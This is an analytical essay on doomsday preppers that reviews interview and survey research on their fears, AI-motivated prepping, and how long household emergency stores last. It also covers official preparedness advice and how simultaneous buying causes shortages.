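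### Why so many mentioned Ebola and ISIS

Thirty-two of the 39 preppers raised Ebola or ISIS, the armed group that had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, without prompting from Mills. These were the two biggest disaster stories in the American news during his fieldwork. Ebola was the top story that October and worried two-thirds of Americans, but it infected only four patients in the United States.

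Preppers therefore worried about much the same things as their neighbours, and had often heard about them from the same television channels. When Mills arrived at Gloria's bungalow in Florida, she was watching a cable news discussion about ISIS attacking the United States, and she later told him she feared such an attack. Four-fifths of preppers picked risks that were in the news that week, so their fears probably did not come mainly from fringe politics or private prophecy.

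The figure is weaker evidence of how seriously they took either threat. Joshua mentioned both and added that they "likely won't come home". Mills did not interview a comparable group of non-preppers, who might have mentioned Ebola just as often. He also did not measure whether anyone bought different supplies as a result. A researcher who repeated the interviews in November 2026 would probably hear a lot about hacked freezers and AI, but that alone would not show that preppers had come to see AI as their main threat.

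News coverage had also led many of them to start prepping. They all said that reports of past disasters, such as Hurricane Katrina or the 2008 financial crisis, had influenced them. Official advice also made prepping seem respectable. Joshua became more interested when he learned from the news that FEMA recommended keeping two weeks of water. Bradley began after officials warned that his part of northern California was prone to floods, and he later prepared for other dangers too. Ray pointed out that in 2008 the president and Congress, whom nobody considered "tin-foil hat" lunatics, had warned that the whole financial system could fail.

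Mills does not think the news fully explains prepping. Millions of people saw the same pictures from New Orleans and bought no supplies. He leaves open why some Americans prepare and others don't, but suggests that some people enjoy becoming self-sufficient whether or not a disaster comes.

### Fetterman's scale of prepping beliefs

Psychologists have looked for part of the answer in personality. Adam Fetterman became interested in preppers through *Doomsday Preppers*, a reality television series about people with elaborate plans to survive the end of civilisation. In *A conversation with Adam Fetterman*, from the European Journal of Personality, he says his team collected ideas from television, message boards and conversations with acquaintances, then turned the recurring themes into a questionnaire.

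The questionnaire has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). Some concern fears that other people will turn dangerous and that resources will run out. Others describe survival as a competition that the strong will win, and the rest cover the need to prepare. A high total score means a bleak view of life after a collapse, but a person can score high without owning any supplies.

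*On Post-apocalyptic and Doomsday Prepping Beliefs* (Fetterman et al., 2019) developed and used the scale in seven studies with 1,034 people in total. High scorers tended to be more cynical, paranoid and conservative, more likely to believe in conspiracies, and more in favor of some groups dominating others. They also tended to be less agreeable and less humble. Two of the studies compared people the researchers called "real" preppers with people who did not prep.

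The traits varied with the kind of belief. Fetterman told the journal that people who feared others and worried about shortages tended to be introverted and anxious. People who saw survival as a contest were less agreeable, less humble and more in favour of social dominance. Belief in the need to prepare was associated with conservatism, conspiracy belief, cynicism and belief in God. A person can therefore agree strongly that households should prepare without sharing the harsher view of human nature, and that difference can't be seen in a single total score.

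The diary studies fit with Mills's interviews. Participants recorded their feelings and experiences each day, and they believed more strongly in the need to prepare after bad experiences. Belief also rose just after the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election in 2016. If the same person's answers change after an election, personality can't be the whole explanation. Fetterman says the studies could not establish what causes these beliefs, but considers the beliefs mostly harmless and perhaps even rational, since a collapsed society would probably run short of resources.

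*The Existential Function of Apocalyptic Beliefs* (Kaslon, Abeyta and Routledge, 2019) reports an experiment that gave only weak support to the idea that cynical people believe more in prepping when their sense that life has meaning is threatened. The threat had no significant effect on cynical students, although it reduced the belief among less cynical ones. The scale also had a weakness, because its four statements about the need to prepare had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.54 among these 206 students. Alpha measures how consistently people answer statements that are supposed to reflect the same belief, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

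### Smith and Thomas's pandemic study

Covid-19 let psychologists study people as they bought supplies. *Doomsday Prepping During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Smith and Thomas, 2021) surveyed 384 people between April and August 2020. The respondents included 249 women, 250 psychology students and 259 people living in Australia, and their average age was 24, so the results are better evidence about Australian students than about committed preppers.

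Participants completed Fetterman's scale and an eight-item questionnaire about survivalist behaviour, such as storing food and water for a major disaster. They also rated how much they had stockpiled because of Covid-19. Smith and Thomas then tested how well age, gender and scores on several psychological questionnaires predicted each result.

| Outcome | Variance explained | Significant predictors |
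|---|---|---|
| Prepping beliefs | 27% | Age, gender, obsessive-compulsive symptoms, intolerance of uncertainty, traditional masculinity |
| Survivalist behaviour | 24% | Age, gender, obsessive-compulsive symptoms, traditional masculinity |
| Covid-19 stockpiling | 26% | Age, gender, obsessive-compulsive symptoms, traditional masculinity, anxiety |

The paper's text gives much higher figures of 52%, 49% and 51%, but these are values of R, the correlation between the predicted and actual scores. The share of variance explained is R squared, which the paper also reports, and 0.52 squared is 0.27. The model therefore left about three-quarters of the variation between people unexplained.

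Individual effects were small to moderate. The two strongest predictors of prepping beliefs were age (standardised coefficient 0.25) and intolerance of uncertainty (0.21). For two otherwise similar people, the model predicts a belief score about a fifth of a standard deviation higher for the one who is a standard deviation less tolerant of uncertainty. An effect of that size can show up clearly in a group of hundreds, but it is little help in predicting what any one prepper is like. The obsessive-compulsive measure was a symptom questionnaire, not a diagnosis.

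Men reported more stockpiling than women. Smith and Thomas found that men were more influenced by seeing other people buy, and more inclined to see the pandemic as a doomsday scenario. These factors accounted for part of the difference, with the first contributing about 0.10 points on a scale from 1 to 4 and the second about 0.02. Living near Covid-19 cases and being medically vulnerable accounted for none of it.

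Smith and Thomas conclude from this that other people's buying and catastrophic thinking influenced panic buying more than real danger did. Their analysis doesn't support such a broad conclusion. It tested what might explain the gap in panic buying between men and women, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how close they lived to cases or how vulnerable they were. Those factors therefore can't explain the gap, but they could still have led both groups to buy more. The reasons participants gave most often were concern about lockdowns, other people's stockpiling and fear of falling ill.

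### Why interviews and questionnaires disagree

Mills's preppers seem to be cautious people who keep a cupboard of tinned food, while high scorers on Fetterman's scale seem to expect their neighbours to attack them. Both descriptions can be accurate because the researchers asked different people about different things.

Mills's participants answered a public appeal and let a foreign academic stay with them. The most suspicious preppers, especially those who keep the location of their supplies secret, would have been the least likely to volunteer. Participants also knew the stereotype of preppers and had reason to play down anything that fitted it. One, Clint, asked Mills whether he seemed "paranoid or crazy". Long visits and tours of their supplies made it harder for participants to put on an act, but the sample still left out people who never replied.

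Most people who answered the questionnaires were not preppers, so even if more cynical students agree more strongly with statements about prepping, it doesn't follow that a typical prepper is very cynical. The wording of the statements also matters. One item is about whether people should "prepare for the collapse of society by stockpiling guns and ammunition". A family with six months of rice and no gun might disagree, while a student with an empty kitchen could agree completely. Fetterman's team took some of its ideas from *Doomsday Preppers*, the series Bradley mentioned to Mills as an example of how he did not prepare, so it is not surprising that the scale reflects the attitudes of people like those on the programme.

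The personality differences may disappear when researchers ask what people have stored instead of what they believe. *Association between personality traits and food stockpiling for disaster* (Harada, Tsuboyama-Kasaoka and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,192 people in five Japanese prefectures that could run short of food after a major earthquake. It compared the 482 who had emergency food with the 710 who did not on five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. No trait differed significantly between the groups. Each extra point of agreeableness was associated with 1% lower adjusted odds of having emergency food, which is practically no difference.

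Social life mattered more. About 56% of people who took part in community activities had stored food, compared with 33% of those who did not. Outgoing people were somewhat more likely to have started storing food, and anxious people were somewhat more likely to have stopped. Women in the sample were more likely than men to have emergency food. Smith and Thomas found the reverse for stockpiling, but Harada and colleagues recruited only people who cooked for their families.

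The result concerns ordinary emergency food kept by Japanese households in an earthquake zone, so it may not apply to American preppers. But it is a good reason for emergency planners to ask people what they have at home rather than use personality scores to predict who will have water when the supply fails.

### Preppers on the left and right

The link Fetterman found between prepping beliefs and conservatism supports the popular idea that prepping is a right-wing activity. Mills examined that idea in a second paper, again using interviews with preppers in 18 states. Mills found that a general fear of disaster mattered more than fear of Barack Obama, though fear of Obama played a part. Many commentators had explained the growth of prepping after 2008 as an extreme reaction to Obama's presidency. The University of Kent's *Forget ‘Obamageddon’, ‘Prepping’ is now part of mainstream US politics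 and culture* summarises Mills's argument.

Many participants in Mills's study believed that Democratic leadership made the United States more vulnerable to terrorism, financial collapse and hostile countries. Mills considers this view ordinary on the American right, so he thinks prepping reflects mainstream conservative politics rather than an extremist fringe. Because he recruited through prepping websites during Obama's second term, he may have met fewer left-wing preppers than he would today.

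Sociological fieldwork from 2026 compares preppers across the political spectrum, with more attention to the left. According to this research, preppers on both sides have lost confidence in institutions and are responding through direct action and solidarity in their communities, contrary to the popular image of the lone survivalist. In this interpretation, prepping is "prefigurative" politics, meaning that people try to live now the way they think society should work. This interpretation fits the Midwestern group who gave talks in libraries better than it fits the Europeans who expected their neighbours to become the main threat.

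Republicans and Democrats in the United States differ more in the disasters they fear than in the supplies they own. In a March 2021 survey, the typical Republican had one more kind of emergency supply than the typical Democrat, while Democrats had done slightly more planning, training and other preparation. After adjusting for income, religious belief and other differences, Republicans prepared slightly less than Democrats. Conservatives may agree more readily that people should stockpile ammunition, but a conservative expecting civil unrest and a liberal expecting a climate disaster can both store two weeks of water.

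### Beliefs about the end of the world

Mills's participants mostly rejected the idea of an apocalypse, but many other Americans expect one. Matthew Billet, a psychologist now at the University of California, Irvine, led a study of how such beliefs affect people's responses to large-scale risks (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026, *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*). The team developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then surveyed 1,409 American adults. About a third agreed that the world would end within their lifetime. Because the team recruited by religious group, including Catholics, Evangelical and Mainline Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people, the figure is only a rough guide to the country as a whole.

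*Apocalypse now?*, a UC Irvine paper by Billet's team, divides belief in the apocalypse into five parts: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine force will cause it, how much personal control the believer has, and whether the outcome will be good or bad. Someone who expects a climate disaster and someone who expects the Second Coming could agree about the timing but differ widely on the rest.

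After answering these questions, each participant read about one randomly chosen type of risk. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, lists economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks, with unregulated AI among the technological ones. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much harm they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget on the problem.

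People who thought the end was near considered the risks more severe and were more likely to support extreme action. Those who thought humans would cause the end also saw more danger, while those who expected a divine cause were less supportive of prevention. These patterns remained after the researchers controlled for political conservatism, neuroticism, conspiracy thinking and religious fundamentalism. They contradict the common assumption that people who expect the end soon will stop caring about the future.

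The team was puzzled that people who expected the end of the world to turn out well tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action. Billet suggested to DW that someone who expects a utopia afterwards, and believes their own actions matter, can cope with threats that distress other people.

The study is only suggestive about AI. If the five groups were of equal size, about 280 people read about technological risks, and AI was only one of those. The survey also measured support for government action, not household preparation, and a person might back martial law against a dangerous technology without having any supplies at home. In the March 2021 survey, Americans with strong beliefs about the end times, including prophecy and a coming struggle between good and evil, did tend to have more supplies, chiefly if they attended religious services often. People may pick up practical skills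 and contacts in a congregation, which would explain why belief alone made less difference.

### Where cyberattacks and AI rank

No known survey ranks AI or cyberattack against preppers' other concerns. The two closest rankings both come from organisations with an interest in prepping. Primal Survivor, a prepping advice website, surveyed 3,000 people in 2023 and reports that extreme weather was the main concern for 54% of those who identified as survivalists. Texas Public Radio's *Why survivalism is going mainstream* (2023) gives figures of 16% for economic collapse, around 14% for international conflict and about 13% for another pandemic. These four figures add up to 97%, so if each person named one main concern, about 3% is left for everything else, including cyberattacks and AI.

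The other ranking comes from a survey of only 200 people by Fortitude Ranch, a company that sells places in rural retreats. Washington Examiner's *Preppers list grid security, EMP attack, and civil war as top threats* reports that a majority named the destruction of the electricity grid as their biggest worry. They also worried that the federal government was doing too little about solar flares and electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy that can damage electrical equipment. Another pandemic and economic collapse leading to violence ranked highly, and 41% listed civil war. The published results contain no figure for AI.

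The two surveys found different top worries, probably because they reached different people. Primal Survivor's broad definition of a survivalist includes families who prepare for hurricanes. Fortitude Ranch reached people likely to be interested in a refuge from social collapse, and its chief executive, Drew Miller, has a commercial reason to publicise such fears. The respondents' ranking of worries can't establish whether their warnings are accurate, though Miller praised their "really good judgment".

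Survey labels may also partly explain why cyberattack ranks low. Preppers tend to think about what they would lose, so someone who worries that hackers will cut off the electricity may choose "grid failure" from a list. Americans in general fear cyberattack about as much as grid failure when a survey offers both. In a 2017 poll cited by Mills, 39.1% were afraid of cyberattacks, 35.7% of a grid collapse and 41.8% of biological warfare. The University of Kent's summary of his later paper also lists cyberattacks among preppers' concerns but gives no percentage.

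All these figures predate the jump in sales in the autumn of 2026, and sales records can't show which danger each customer had in mind. A useful new survey would have separate questions about the cause people fear and the service they expect to lose.

### People who prepare for AI

A small number of people name AI as their reason for prepping. The best-known descriptions of them come from Rob Price's 2025 reporting for Business Insider. Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* retells Price's interview with an AI researcher identified by the pseudonym Henry. Henry thought there was roughly a 50% chance that AI would become advanced enough to threaten humanity within the next few years. He wanted to build a shelter with high-quality air filters and three years of food, mainly to protect himself from pathogens made with the help of AI.

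Others sell protection. The entrepreneur Ulrik Horn founded Fønix to produce $39,000 shelters against engineered pathogens, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. James Norris built a "survival sanctuary" at an undisclosed place in Southeast Asia and helps clients create their own. He also calls for a halt to advanced AI development unless its makers can prove it safe. Both men may be sincere, but they earn more if other people share their fears.

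Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a different reason for wanting a bunker. Fortune (2025) reports that he told his team in 2023 that OpenAI would "definitely" build one before releasing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. He expected governments to want the technology so badly that its creators would need protection. The account comes from people who were present, as reported in the book *Empire of AI*, and describes only a plan. Such a bunker would protect a few valuable employees from being targeted by other people, a threat most households don't face.

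Some people who expect AGI soon change their financial plans instead. Haroon Choudery, a former Facebook employee, told Price he had only a few years left to build wealth for himself and his children before AI made work like his irrelevant. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that he had stopped saving for retirement because he couldn't imagine the money sitting in an account until he was 60. When Smith and Thomas asked what else people were preparing for, the answers included losing jobs to automation, alongside more ordinary worries.

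Mills's preppers doubted that they would need a few months' food, while Henry saw a 50% chance of a danger that would require three years' worth. The preppers practised all-hazards preparation, but a filtered shelter protects mainly against airborne threats. Henry's 50% estimate also includes dangers that a shelter couldn't protect him from. Suppose a buyer accepts that figure but thinks only one in ten of those outcomes would be a pandemic that a shelter could get them through. The relevant probability is then 5%, and a $39,000 shelter is worth buying only if the buyer values the protection at more than $780,000. Many people would value their own life at more than that, so the purchase could still make sense if the shelter works and they reach it in time.

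Less wealthy people who worry about AI favour something closer to ordinary prepping. *On prepping personal households for AI doom scenarios*, an online forum post, argues that nobody can predict what an AI takeover would look like from inside a home, so it is hard to choose equipment for a particular disaster. It recommends water, food, blankets and torches because they are cheap and might help. It gives a less certain answer on whether to keep saving for a retirement more than ten years away. Norman's *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* also offers a short practical checklist.

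These examples can't show how common such preparation is. Price chose people with striking stories, so researchers who had only bought some extra water were less likely to be included. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University whom Price also interviewed, pointed out that the most alarming theories come mainly from people inside the AI industry. He said that like-minded people in Silicon Valley live and work together, read the same forums and can find it hard to give up an extreme view.

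Thorstad's explanation could account for how a belief spreads among friends even if it is false, but it doesn't show that the belief is false, since people who work on AI may be the first to notice what it can do. Mills's preppers formed their worries in a similar way, but from national television, so they heard about many dangers and prepared for a range of them. Someone who hears mostly about AI is more likely to prepare only for that. Thorstad has slightly increased his savings because of AI, and those savings would also help if he lost his job for some other reason.

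## Household stores: how long they last and when buying them causes shortages

A family with six months of rice and three days of water has a store that lasts only three days if the tap water stops. Preppers usually describe a store by its food, though. Floyd told Mills he had 90 to 180 days' worth of food, and Henry wanted three years' worth.

### The scarcest essential sets the limit

To find out how long a store will last, divide the stock of each essential by the amount the household uses in a day. The smallest answer is the limit:

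D = min (Sᵢ / uᵢ)

Here D is the number of days the store lasts, Sᵢ is the stock of item i and uᵢ is its daily use. Suppose a family of four, one of whom takes two tablets a day for high blood pressure, has the following supplies.

| Essential | Stock | Daily use | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 36 litres | 12 litres | 3 |
| Food | 72,000 kcal | 8,000 kcal | 9 |
| Medicine | 28 tablets | 2 tablets | 14 |
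| Power | 60 watt-hours in power banks | 15 watt-hours | 4 |
| Cash | £120 | £20 | 6 |

The family can manage for three days before its water runs out, so another week of food would not help. Another 24 litres of water would add only one day, because the power banks run out on the fourth.

The family can lower some of the daily figures. If they switch their phones off between calls, the power banks might last a week. Water use is harder to cut. The 12 litres come from the UK government's checklist *Be ready for emergencies*, which recommends three litres per person per day for drinking and warns that cooking and washing need more. *Resilience on Tap* (Allala and Dennings, 2026) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control sets a minimum of one gallon (about 3.8 litres) for drinking and hygiene. At that rate the family's water would run out in under two and a half days.

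Some items also depend on others. Dried pasta needs water and heat, so if half of the family's food needs cooking and they have no camping stove, nine days of food become four and a half. In City Prepping's beginner's guide *Getting Started* (2026), the prepper Kris asks readers to imagine discovering during a power cut that most of the meals in the pantry require electricity.

The limit applies only to services that have failed. If card payments stop but the taps still run, the family needs its £120 but not its bottled water. The limit also depends on who lives in the home. A home oxygen concentrator, a machine that supplies extra oxygen to someone with lung disease, may draw about 300 watts. The family's power banks hold enough energy to run one for 12 minutes. For a person who depends on it, the other supplies are of little use until somebody finds another source of power or oxygen.

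### Why rare long outages matter

A store is more useful the more of an outage it covers, but nobody knows in advance how long an outage will last. One way to compare stores is to calculate the average number of days a household would spend without supplies. If T is the length of the outage and s is the number of days the store lasts, the average shortfall is the area under the survival function beyond s:

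Average days without supplies = ∫ₛ^∞ P(T > t) dt

The survival function, P(T > t), is the probability that the outage lasts longer than t days. If the outage length follows an exponential distribution with an average of four days, the survival function is e^(−t/4), and a household with s days of supplies falls short by an average of 4e^(−s/4) days. If the distribution has the same average but a longer tail, with survival function (1 + t/8)^(−3), the average shortfall is 4(1 + s/8)^(−2) days.

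| Store | Days without supplies, exponential | Days without supplies, longer tail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 days | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 7 days | 0.70 | 1.1 |
| 14 days | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 30 days | 0.002 | 0.18 |

The choice of curve hardly matters for a household with three days of supplies, but with two weeks of supplies, the shortfall is more than four times as large under the longer-tailed curve. This is mainly because long outages last longer under that curve. An outage that has already lasted two weeks will continue for another 11 days on average, compared with four under the exponential curve, where the expected remaining time is the same as on the first day. The chance that an outage will last more than 14 days differs less, at 4.8% for the longer-tailed curve and 3% for the exponential.

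The longer tail is probably more realistic for a serious failure. Engineers tend to fix the easy faults first, so an outage that lasts more than two weeks is likely to involve something difficult, such as a transformer that has to come from abroad or an intruder nobody can find. But both curves are illustrations, because there have been too few long cyberattacks on utilities to fit a curve to, and most ordinary power cuts last hours.

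The table also shows that the benefit of extra supplies falls quickly. The first three days of supplies prevent about two days of shortage on average. Going from 14 days to 30 takes more than five times as much water and food as the first three, but prevents only between an eighth and a third of a day of shortage. A household that can afford only a small supply should therefore still buy it. Someone considering a year's supply should be fairly sure that long disasters are much more likely than either curve implies.

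Outages can last longer than any ordinary household's stores. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households for *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (2018). From the hurricane to the end of that year, households went an average of 84 days without electricity and 68 days without water. Two weeks of stored water would have helped, but it would have covered only about a fifth of the time without water. After that, people depended on deliveries, neighbours, springs and repairs.

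### What governments advise

Most official advice aims for three days of self-sufficiency. On 3 November 2026 the European Commission published its Population Preparedness Guidelines, which recommend that people be able to look after themselves for the first 72 hours of a crisis, while public help gets under way. The Brussels Times' *EU proposes annual preparedness day to ready citizens for future crises* (2026) reports that the guidelines also cover teaching preparedness to young children, making plans accessible to disabled people, and improving public warnings. They are addressed to national governments but do not bind them, and households have no legal duty to store anything.

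In March 2025, the EU had already urged its 450 million citizens to store enough food, water and other essentials to last at least 72 hours. Associated Press (2025) reported that officials cited cyberattacks, war, climate change and disease as reasons. Hadja Lahbib, the commissioner responsible, calls 72 hours an "internationally recognised benchmark" in Euronews' *Europe wants households ready for crises. But what if you can't prepare?* (2026).

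Modern Scot's *Governments Across the World Urge Households to Prepare Emergency Supplies* (2026) reviews official advice in 48 countries and finds a wider range of recommendations. Britain's three-year campaign, launched on 22 October, recommends three days of supplies. Japan, where earthquakes can cut off whole towns, recommends at least three days and preferably a week. South Korea, which is still technically at war, extends its civil-defence advice to a month. The Red Cross's *Emergency Preparedness Guide* for southern California recommends three days of supplies in a bag that one person can carry and two weeks of supplies at home for the whole family.

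The differences are partly about purpose. Three days is roughly how long governments think they need to organise help and reach the people who need it most. The British campaign gives this reason, and it is a good one for a flood in one county, because emergency services can concentrate on a care home if everybody else has something to eat.

That reason is weaker in a wide-area disruption, because help may not reach most people on the fourth day. In the example above, where outages last four days on average, between 38% and 47% of them would outlast a three-day store. The US advice is better suited to wide-area disruptions. But people are more likely to act on the official European target, and if a government asked for a month's supplies, most families might store nothing. Kris of City Prepping combines the two by telling beginners to store enough for three days first and then work towards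 two or three weeks, over a year and within a monthly budget.

Official lists also cover more than food. The UK government recommends a battery or wind-up radio, a power bank, cash in coins as well as notes, written phone numbers and printed instructions for any medical equipment. Several of these cost almost nothing, and in a communications failure a written phone number could be more useful than extra tins of food.

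### What American households hold

FEMA's annual survey provides the best regular evidence on household stores, and the most recent results available are from 2024. PRIA's *FEMA Polls Households* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the agency asked for public comments on a plan to restart the survey with the same questions.

Few people in the 2024 survey could last more than two weeks without water or power, so most households probably fall short of the Red Cross's target for a family at home. The Pediatric Pandemic Network's summary doesn't give the share who could manage for three days, so we can't tell how many Americans would meet the European target.

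FEMA's 2023 survey found that 48% of adults had assembled or updated supplies in the previous year, up from 33% in 2022. Over the same period, the share who had signed up for alerts and warnings fell from 46% to 36%. If these figures reflect a real change in behaviour, the fall in sign-ups outweighs the rise in supplies, because someone who hears a warning early can fill the bath with water, charge the phones and collect a prescription.

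The 48% figure measures recent activity rather than stock, so someone who bought one torch could say yes, while someone who filled a cellar in 2020 and has not touched it since should say no. The share of adults who felt prepared is even less informative. American Rifleman's *FEMA Notes Decline In Disaster Preparedness* reports that it peaked at 59% in 2019, the year before a pandemic in which shoppers emptied store shelves.

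People seem to store more when they expect a particular danger. In areas where hurricanes are a high risk, 96% of respondents thought one was likely to affect them, and 53% had assembled or updated supplies for it. In areas at high risk of river flooding, the figures were 43% and 20%. Cyberattacks have no season or flood plain to remind people of the risk, so most of the supplies people have when one happens will be ones they bought for some other reason.

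Living through a disaster can lead people to store supplies, just as a visible danger can. Smith and Thomas cite a study that found 68% of Hong Kong households had three days of food after the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease. The figure doesn't show how many households had that much before the outbreak, and many kitchens contain three days of food anyway.

American Rifleman reports that 72% of Americans in the 2024 survey also expected help from family after a disaster. This is reasonable if the disaster is a tornado and the relatives live in the next state. But if the same failure cuts off water to both households, each is relying on supplies the other doesn't have.

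### Who cannot build or manage a store

Official advice tends to assume that a household has some spare money, storage space and someone strong enough to stock it. FEMA found that 41% of socioeconomically disadvantaged people had assembled or updated supplies in the past year, compared with 50% of everyone else. The gap was 11 percentage points for emergency savings (24% versus 35%) and 12 points for documenting and insuring property.

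Disadvantaged people and others barely differed in preparations that cost little or nothing. 37% of disadvantaged people had made a plan, compared with 38% of others, and 31% of both groups had learned their evacuation routes. Cost is therefore a likelier reason than lack of interest for disadvantaged people lagging behind on other preparations, since less interested people should have lagged behind on these too. The survey can't rule out other reasons, such as a lack of storage space.

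Buying emergency supplies gradually spreads the cost but does not reduce it. The UK government suggests adding an item or two during ordinary shopping trips, choosing food the family would eat anyway, and checking dates every six months. A family that does this spends little extra in the long run because it eventually eats the food, but it still has to pay for the food before needing it. A parent who runs out of money before the end of each month cannot do this. The government also suggests that people donate spare items, but a poor household cannot count on donations to have water in an emergency.

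Storing water also takes space and strength. At three litres per person per day, two weeks of drinking water for four people comes to 168 litres and weighs 168 kilograms. A family with a garage and a car can buy and store this in an afternoon. An 80-year-old on the fourth floor may not be able to carry it, and a family of four in one rented room may not have space for it. FEMA found that 28% of people aged 60 and over had made a plan, compared with 41% of younger adults, though both groups were about equally likely to feel prepared.

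Medicine is harder to store than food. Doctors and insurers limit how much a patient can collect at once, some drugs need a refrigerator, and controlled drugs have stricter rules. Official advice in Britain is for patients to ask for a repeat prescription up to five working days before they need it. A patient who always does this may have a spare week's supply, but building up a month's would require a change in the rules.

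For people in England, Scotland and Wales who use electrical medical equipment, the most useful step may be to join the free Priority Services Register rather than to buy supplies. The register tells their energy and water suppliers that they need extra support during an interruption. Many other households also qualify, including those with children under five. Registration cannot guarantee a generator if thousands of registered customers lose power together.

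Confidence in preparing also varies with income and age. Half of American adults both believed that preparing would help and felt able to do it, but the share was 45% among people earning under $25,000 a year and 39% among those aged 60 and over. Some people in these groups may be right to doubt that a checklist written for someone else would get them through. Low confidence also appears outside the United States. Only 8% felt prepared in a University of Latvia survey, according to a Euronews summary.

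### Evidence that stores reduce harm

Governments have recommended emergency kits for decades with very little research on whether they work. Tara Heagele, a nursing researcher, reviewed the literature in *Lack of Evidence Supporting the Effectiveness of Disaster Supply Kits* (2016) and did not find evidence that would justify treating possession of a kit as a measure of readiness. Researchers had often counted how many households owned kits but had rarely followed people through a disaster to see whether the owners fared better.

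This gap in the evidence doesn't show that kits fail. Researchers can't ethically leave half a town without water to compare it with the other half. Surveys after a disaster are hard to interpret because people with well-stocked cupboards also tend to be richer, healthier and better housed, and would probably have fared better than others even without the supplies. A convincing study would need to record what households had stored before the disaster, compare households with similar incomes and health, and count missed doses of medicine, cases of dehydration, emergency calls and risky journeys.

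The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal gives some idea of what such a study might find. The mainland of both countries lost power shortly after midday on 28 April, and grid operators had restored almost all of it by the next morning. Card payments, mobile networks, lifts and traffic lights failed in many places. Banknotes, torches and battery radios were useful that evening, but most stored food was not needed because people could eat what was already in the kitchen. Rescuers had to help about 35,000 passengers off stopped trains, and while stranded they could not reach any supplies they had at home.

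The blackout also showed that backup equipment can be deadly. Three members of one family in Galicia died, apparently of carbon monoxide poisoning from a generator they were reportedly using to run a breathing machine. A carbon monoxide alarm, or a battery made for the machine, would have reduced the risk.

The Texas blackouts of February 2021 lasted longer and happened in freezing weather. State officials counted 246 deaths connected with the storm, about two-thirds from extreme cold and 19 from carbon monoxide. Sleeping bags and warm clothing, both on the British checklist, would plausibly have saved some of the people who died of cold. But most homes contain blankets, and officials did not record how many of the dead had them or could use them. The carbon monoxide deaths show the harm from improvised heating and power much more clearly than the cold deaths show the benefit of a kit.

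Kishore and colleagues attributed about a third of the deaths in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria to delayed or interrupted medical care. An extra month of tablets at home might have prevented some of these deaths, but it would not have helped patients who needed dialysis or surgery.

Puerto Rico's water figures are stronger evidence for keeping supplies at home. Allala and Dennings report that the island received 31 million gallons of water after the hurricane, most of it in single-use bottles. For about 3.3 million residents, that is a little over nine gallons each, or nine days' supply at the official American minimum of a gallon a day. If every home had stored two weeks of water before the hurricane, the island would have started with about one and a half times as much as the relief effort delivered, and people would have had it on the first morning.

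This calculation assumes that the storm would have spared the bottles and that people would otherwise have gone short, so it doesn't measure an actual health benefit. Even without a trial, though, it is almost certain that stored water helps when the taps fail and that essential medicine helps when the pharmacy is shut. Warm bedding, cash and radios plausibly help too. No one has good evidence for larger claims, such as that families with a standard kit are less likely to die in a disaster. Until someone does the research, governments should promote the few items with an obvious use and stop treating a full checklist as proof of safety.

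### How buying at the same time empties the shelves

When a household stocks up in an ordinary week, shops reorder and the next delivery replaces what the household bought, so no one goes without. In surge buying, many households stock up at the same time, usually after a scare, and supply cannot keep up.

If every home raises its supplies from 3 days' worth to 14, each buys 11 days' worth on top of its normal purchases. Spread over a year, this adds 3% to demand (11/365). If every home does it in the same week, households buy 18 days' worth that week instead of 7, about 2.6 times the normal amount.

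| Time taken to buy | Demand if every home buys | Demand if one home in four buys |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.03 times normal | 1.01 times normal |
| 12 weeks | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 4 weeks | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| 1 week | 2.57 | 1.39 |

The households end up with the same stores in every row, and only the timing differs. If shops and their warehouses held enough stock for ten days of normal sales, and deliveries continued at the usual rate, demand at 2.57 times normal would use up that stock in a little over six days.

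Sales of some products would rise far more than these averages, because households stock up mainly on food that keeps. If tins, rice and other long-lasting foods normally made up a quarter of what people ate, and all 11 extra days of food came from them, their sales that week would be more than seven times normal. Shops could then run out of tinned food even if the country had plenty of food overall. The increase could be even larger for bottled water, because many families normally drink tap water and buy none.

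Empty shelves then give other people a reason to buy. A shopper who sees the last six tins of tomatoes may sensibly take four, even if they know there is no real shortage, because they expect the next person to do the same. Bank runs work in a similar way, with depositors withdrawing money because others are. "Panic buying" is therefore a misleading name for much of this behaviour. Smith and Thomas cite research in which consumers felt pressure to stockpile after seeing their peers stockpiling.

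Shortages caused by a rush of buying hurt people who could not buy earlier. Someone who has to wait for Friday's pay can't stock up on Tuesday, and a nurse whose shift ends at 9 p.m. can buy only what other shoppers have left.

### Covid-19 and the Colonial Pipeline

British grocery sales in March 2020 fit this account quite well. The market research company Kantar reported that sales in the four weeks to 22 March were 20.6% higher than a year earlier. Spread evenly, the increase is slightly less than six extra days of groceries per household. That figure overstates how much people stored, because they were also starting to eat at home instead of in canteens and restaurants. The extra buying still cleared the shelves of pasta, toilet paper and soap because it was concentrated in a few products and late in the month.

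In *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021), O'Connell, de Paula and Smith analysed records of what British households bought. They found that most of the increase came from more households than usual buying long-lasting products, while the average amount per trip rose only slightly. They concluded that limits on how many packets each customer could buy were unlikely to prevent shortages. All income groups bought more, but the largest increases were among wealthier households.

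This record of purchases is a better guide to surge buying than Smith and Thomas's questionnaire, which relied on what mostly young Australians said about themselves. It also makes preppers an unlikely cause of the surge, because there are too few of them to explain a rise spread over so many homes. Those who had stocked up in 2019 could also have stayed out of the shops, though no one appears to have measured whether they did.

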